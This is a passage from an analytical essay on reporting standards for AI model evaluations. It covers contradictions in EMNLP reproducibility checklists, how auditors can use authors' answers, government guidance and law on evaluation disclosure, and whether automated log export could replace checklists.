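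In some checklists, authors also contradicted themselves, for instance by saying that they had not used or created any data, code or models and then saying that they had documented them. The share of such checklists is 6% in the paper's abstract, but in its results section it is 15.5% for the main track (281 checklists) and 18.1% for Findings. The higher figures are more credible because they come with a breakdown. An online form could prevent these contradictions by disabling the detailed questions when the general answer is "no".

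Authors answered "yes" more often to questions about reproducibility than to those about ethics and social impact. Jinnath and Zhao linked most of the "yes" answers to the sections that authors had cited, but left checking whether the answers were true for future work. One checklist contained more than 40 references to fewer than five sections, so a reviewer would have had to reread the same pages for many questions.

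Authors may also have a reason to answer "yes". Jinnath and Zhao cite a study by Magnusson and colleagues (2023) of 10,405 anonymous submissions with an earlier checklist. Papers with more "yes" answers were accepted more often. Better papers probably justify more "yes" answers, so this doesn't show that ticking boxes improves a paper's chances. But authors who believe it does may tick too many, and some authors in that study gave the same answer to every question.

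Vishwarupe and colleagues want the NeurIPS conference to set standards for safety claims. NeurIPS introduced a checklist in 2021, and the EMNLP checklist draws on it. Similar problems are therefore likely at NeurIPS, but the EMNLP figures can't show how common they are there. Jinnath and Zhao want other conferences studied before anyone assumes the pattern is general.

### How an auditor can use authors' answers

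A "yes" on a checklist can help a rater find the reported details. If a safety evaluation's checklist gives Appendix C as the location of the sampling settings, the rater can go straight there and score what it contains. The rater shouldn't give credit for the "yes" itself, because the appendix may list the temperature but omit the token limit, or the researchers may have revised the paper after completing the checklist.

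A "no" on a checklist is more believable than a "yes", since authors gain little by falsely admitting an omission. But the checklist may contain a setting that the paper lacks, because EMNLP lets authors supply the missing information when they explain a "no". An auditor who counts linked material should count these explanations too.

"N/A" made up 30.9% of answers in the main track, and an auditor has to judge separately whether each of those items applies. A team might choose "N/A" for scaffolds because it used none, or because it doesn't think of its retry script as a scaffold. If an audit excludes every item marked "N/A", authors can raise their measured adherence by choosing "N/A" more often.

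Authors' checklist answers can't replace a rater, but they are worth comparing with the rater's scores. If authors often tick "yes" for the grader's instructions but raters often find only a one-line summary, the item probably needs clearer wording.

### Official guidance and law

Governments have begun to set expectations for AI evaluators, and the most detailed guidance is voluntary.

NIST released AI 800-2, its draft guidance on automated benchmark tests, in January 2026. One of its three main parts covers analysing and reporting results. Comments closed on 31 March, but the NIST centre's news list showed no final version in early December. The centre has since moved on to trials with human participants, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on 24 November, open for comment until 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence",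 which has replaced "AI" in the centre's name.) According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and helps industry write voluntary standards.

A voluntary standard can still have some force, because an auditor can check whether a developer that claims to follow it actually does. In a separate draft on AI documentation, NIST explains that "shall" marks requirements only for organisations that claim to conform.

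The International Network's guide tells evaluators to record "the model version, provider, code commit hash, and all relevant protocol settings" and to keep full logs from the tested model and the grader model. This would preserve most of what a second team needs to rerun the evaluation, but the guide doesn't require evaluators to publish their logs.

The AAIMES Network post on what evaluators should share, Canada's contribution to the same network's guidance, goes further on disclosure. It recommends that evaluators give details of the model, "including the version and any other settings that could modulate evaluation results", such as temperature and the system and user prompts. Evaluators who use an automated grader should also provide "the prompt and model-version for the secondary LLM used as a judge". The post recommends openness by default, with exceptions for dangerous test items,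 ways to bypass safeguards, and questions that later models might train on. Evaluators who withhold a dataset should explain how they built and validated it.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has more legal weight. Signing it is voluntary, but it is one way for developers to show that they meet binding duties under the AI Act. The International Network notes that an appendix to the code requires evaluations to demonstrate "internal validity, external validity, and reproducibility". Signatories give the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model, but they have to publish a summary only where needed to assess or reduce serious risks. Outsiders could therefore be unable to rerun an evaluation that satisfies the regulator.

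As enacted in September 2025, California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results and the role of outside evaluators, when they release a new frontier model. Violations can cost up to $1 million each. However, the law doesn't specifically require developers to publish prompts, sampling settings or grader instructions. They can also redact trade secrets and security details, though they must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years.

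| Source | Force | Details for a rerun | Public? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| International Network | Voluntary | Version, provider, code version, settings, full logs | Not required |
| AAIMES Network (Canada) | Voluntary | Version, temperature, prompts, grader's version and prompt | By default, with exceptions |
| EU code | Optional to sign, backed by binding law | Evaluations must be reproducible | Detailed report to the AI Office, sometimes a public summary |
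| California's SB 53 | Binding | Summary of assessments and results | Yes, with redactions |

Few of these documents are both legally binding and usefully detailed. A regulator could achieve both by making the Canadian list compulsory, with the same exceptions for dangerous material. The AAIMES Network warns that "overly rigid approaches risk encouraging gaming or limiting innovation", which is a reasonable concern about a fixed list of settings. But a list can accept "not adjustable" as an answer for models without a temperature setting.

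Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported in August that US officials had finished a framework for evaluating advanced models but had not released the document or its metrics. Without these, outsiders can't check whether an evaluation follows the framework.

### Checklists or exported logs

One objection to checklists is that they create work without changing what researchers do. If each EMNLP team spent half an hour on its answers, the checklists for accepted papers alone took about 1,600 hours. The answers include hundreds of contradictions. A checklist completed at submission also comes too late to change much. For example, a team that didn't save its grader's replies when it ran the evaluation can't recover them when it fills in the form.

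The objection is right about timing, but a checklist is meant to improve reporting as well as conduct. Stating the temperature in a paper helps a second team rerun the evaluation, even if the checklist did not change the temperature used. Standard forms may also save work. NIST says that many stakeholders, mostly from industry, expect standardised documentation to take less time and expertise to write and read. Although this is not a measured saving, it is plausible for a developer that now answers similar questions separately for customers, regulators and outside evaluators.

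Software could instead record the details during the run. The project Every Eval Ever provides a shared format for evaluation results, so that logs from Inspect and other tools can go into one database. For the 200-request refusal test, an export could include the model identifier, token limit and number of runs without anyone having to remember them. A program could then flag any empty field before the team published its score.

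A shared format is a better way to collect settings than asking authors to tick a box, but it doesn't guarantee complete records. Most of the records that *Evaluation Cards* checked lacked basic settings, partly because many came from leaderboards and other sources that had already lost them. An export made directly from the original log should be much more complete, but it can't include anything the log didn't capture, such as the temperature that a reseller applied to Marks and Vollberg's requests.

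A team can also export only its best run. The International Network recommends labelling each log as a debugging, development or final run and recording how the runs relate. It also recommends preregistration, in which a team documents and approves its experiments before testing the model. An auditor could compare the plan with the labelled logs to see whether the team had dropped a run or changed the scoring rule. Unlike a checklist at submission, a plan made before testing could discourage the team from doing either.

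Even when a test is too dangerous to publish in full, a developer could remove the questions and replies from the log and publish the model version, token limit, number of runs and grader version. The published file would not be enough for a rerun, but it would show exactly which parts an outside party would have to hold.

Automatic export could capture most of the settings, so editors or reviewers would have fewer answers to check by hand. Authors would still need a short written checklist for choices whose reasons aren't in the logs.

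A conference could test an alternative to the usual checklist by randomly assigning submissions to two groups. Authors in one group would complete the checklist, while those in the other would export their settings and answer a few questions, and an editor would compare their answers with the paper. Raters who didn't know which group each paper was in would then score the published papers. If 40% of papers in the checklist group contained everything needed for a rerun, the conference would need about 390 papers in each group to have a good chance of detecting an increase to 50%. In 2025, EMNLP accepted more than four times the total needed, although only some of its papers evaluate models in a way that suits the experiment.
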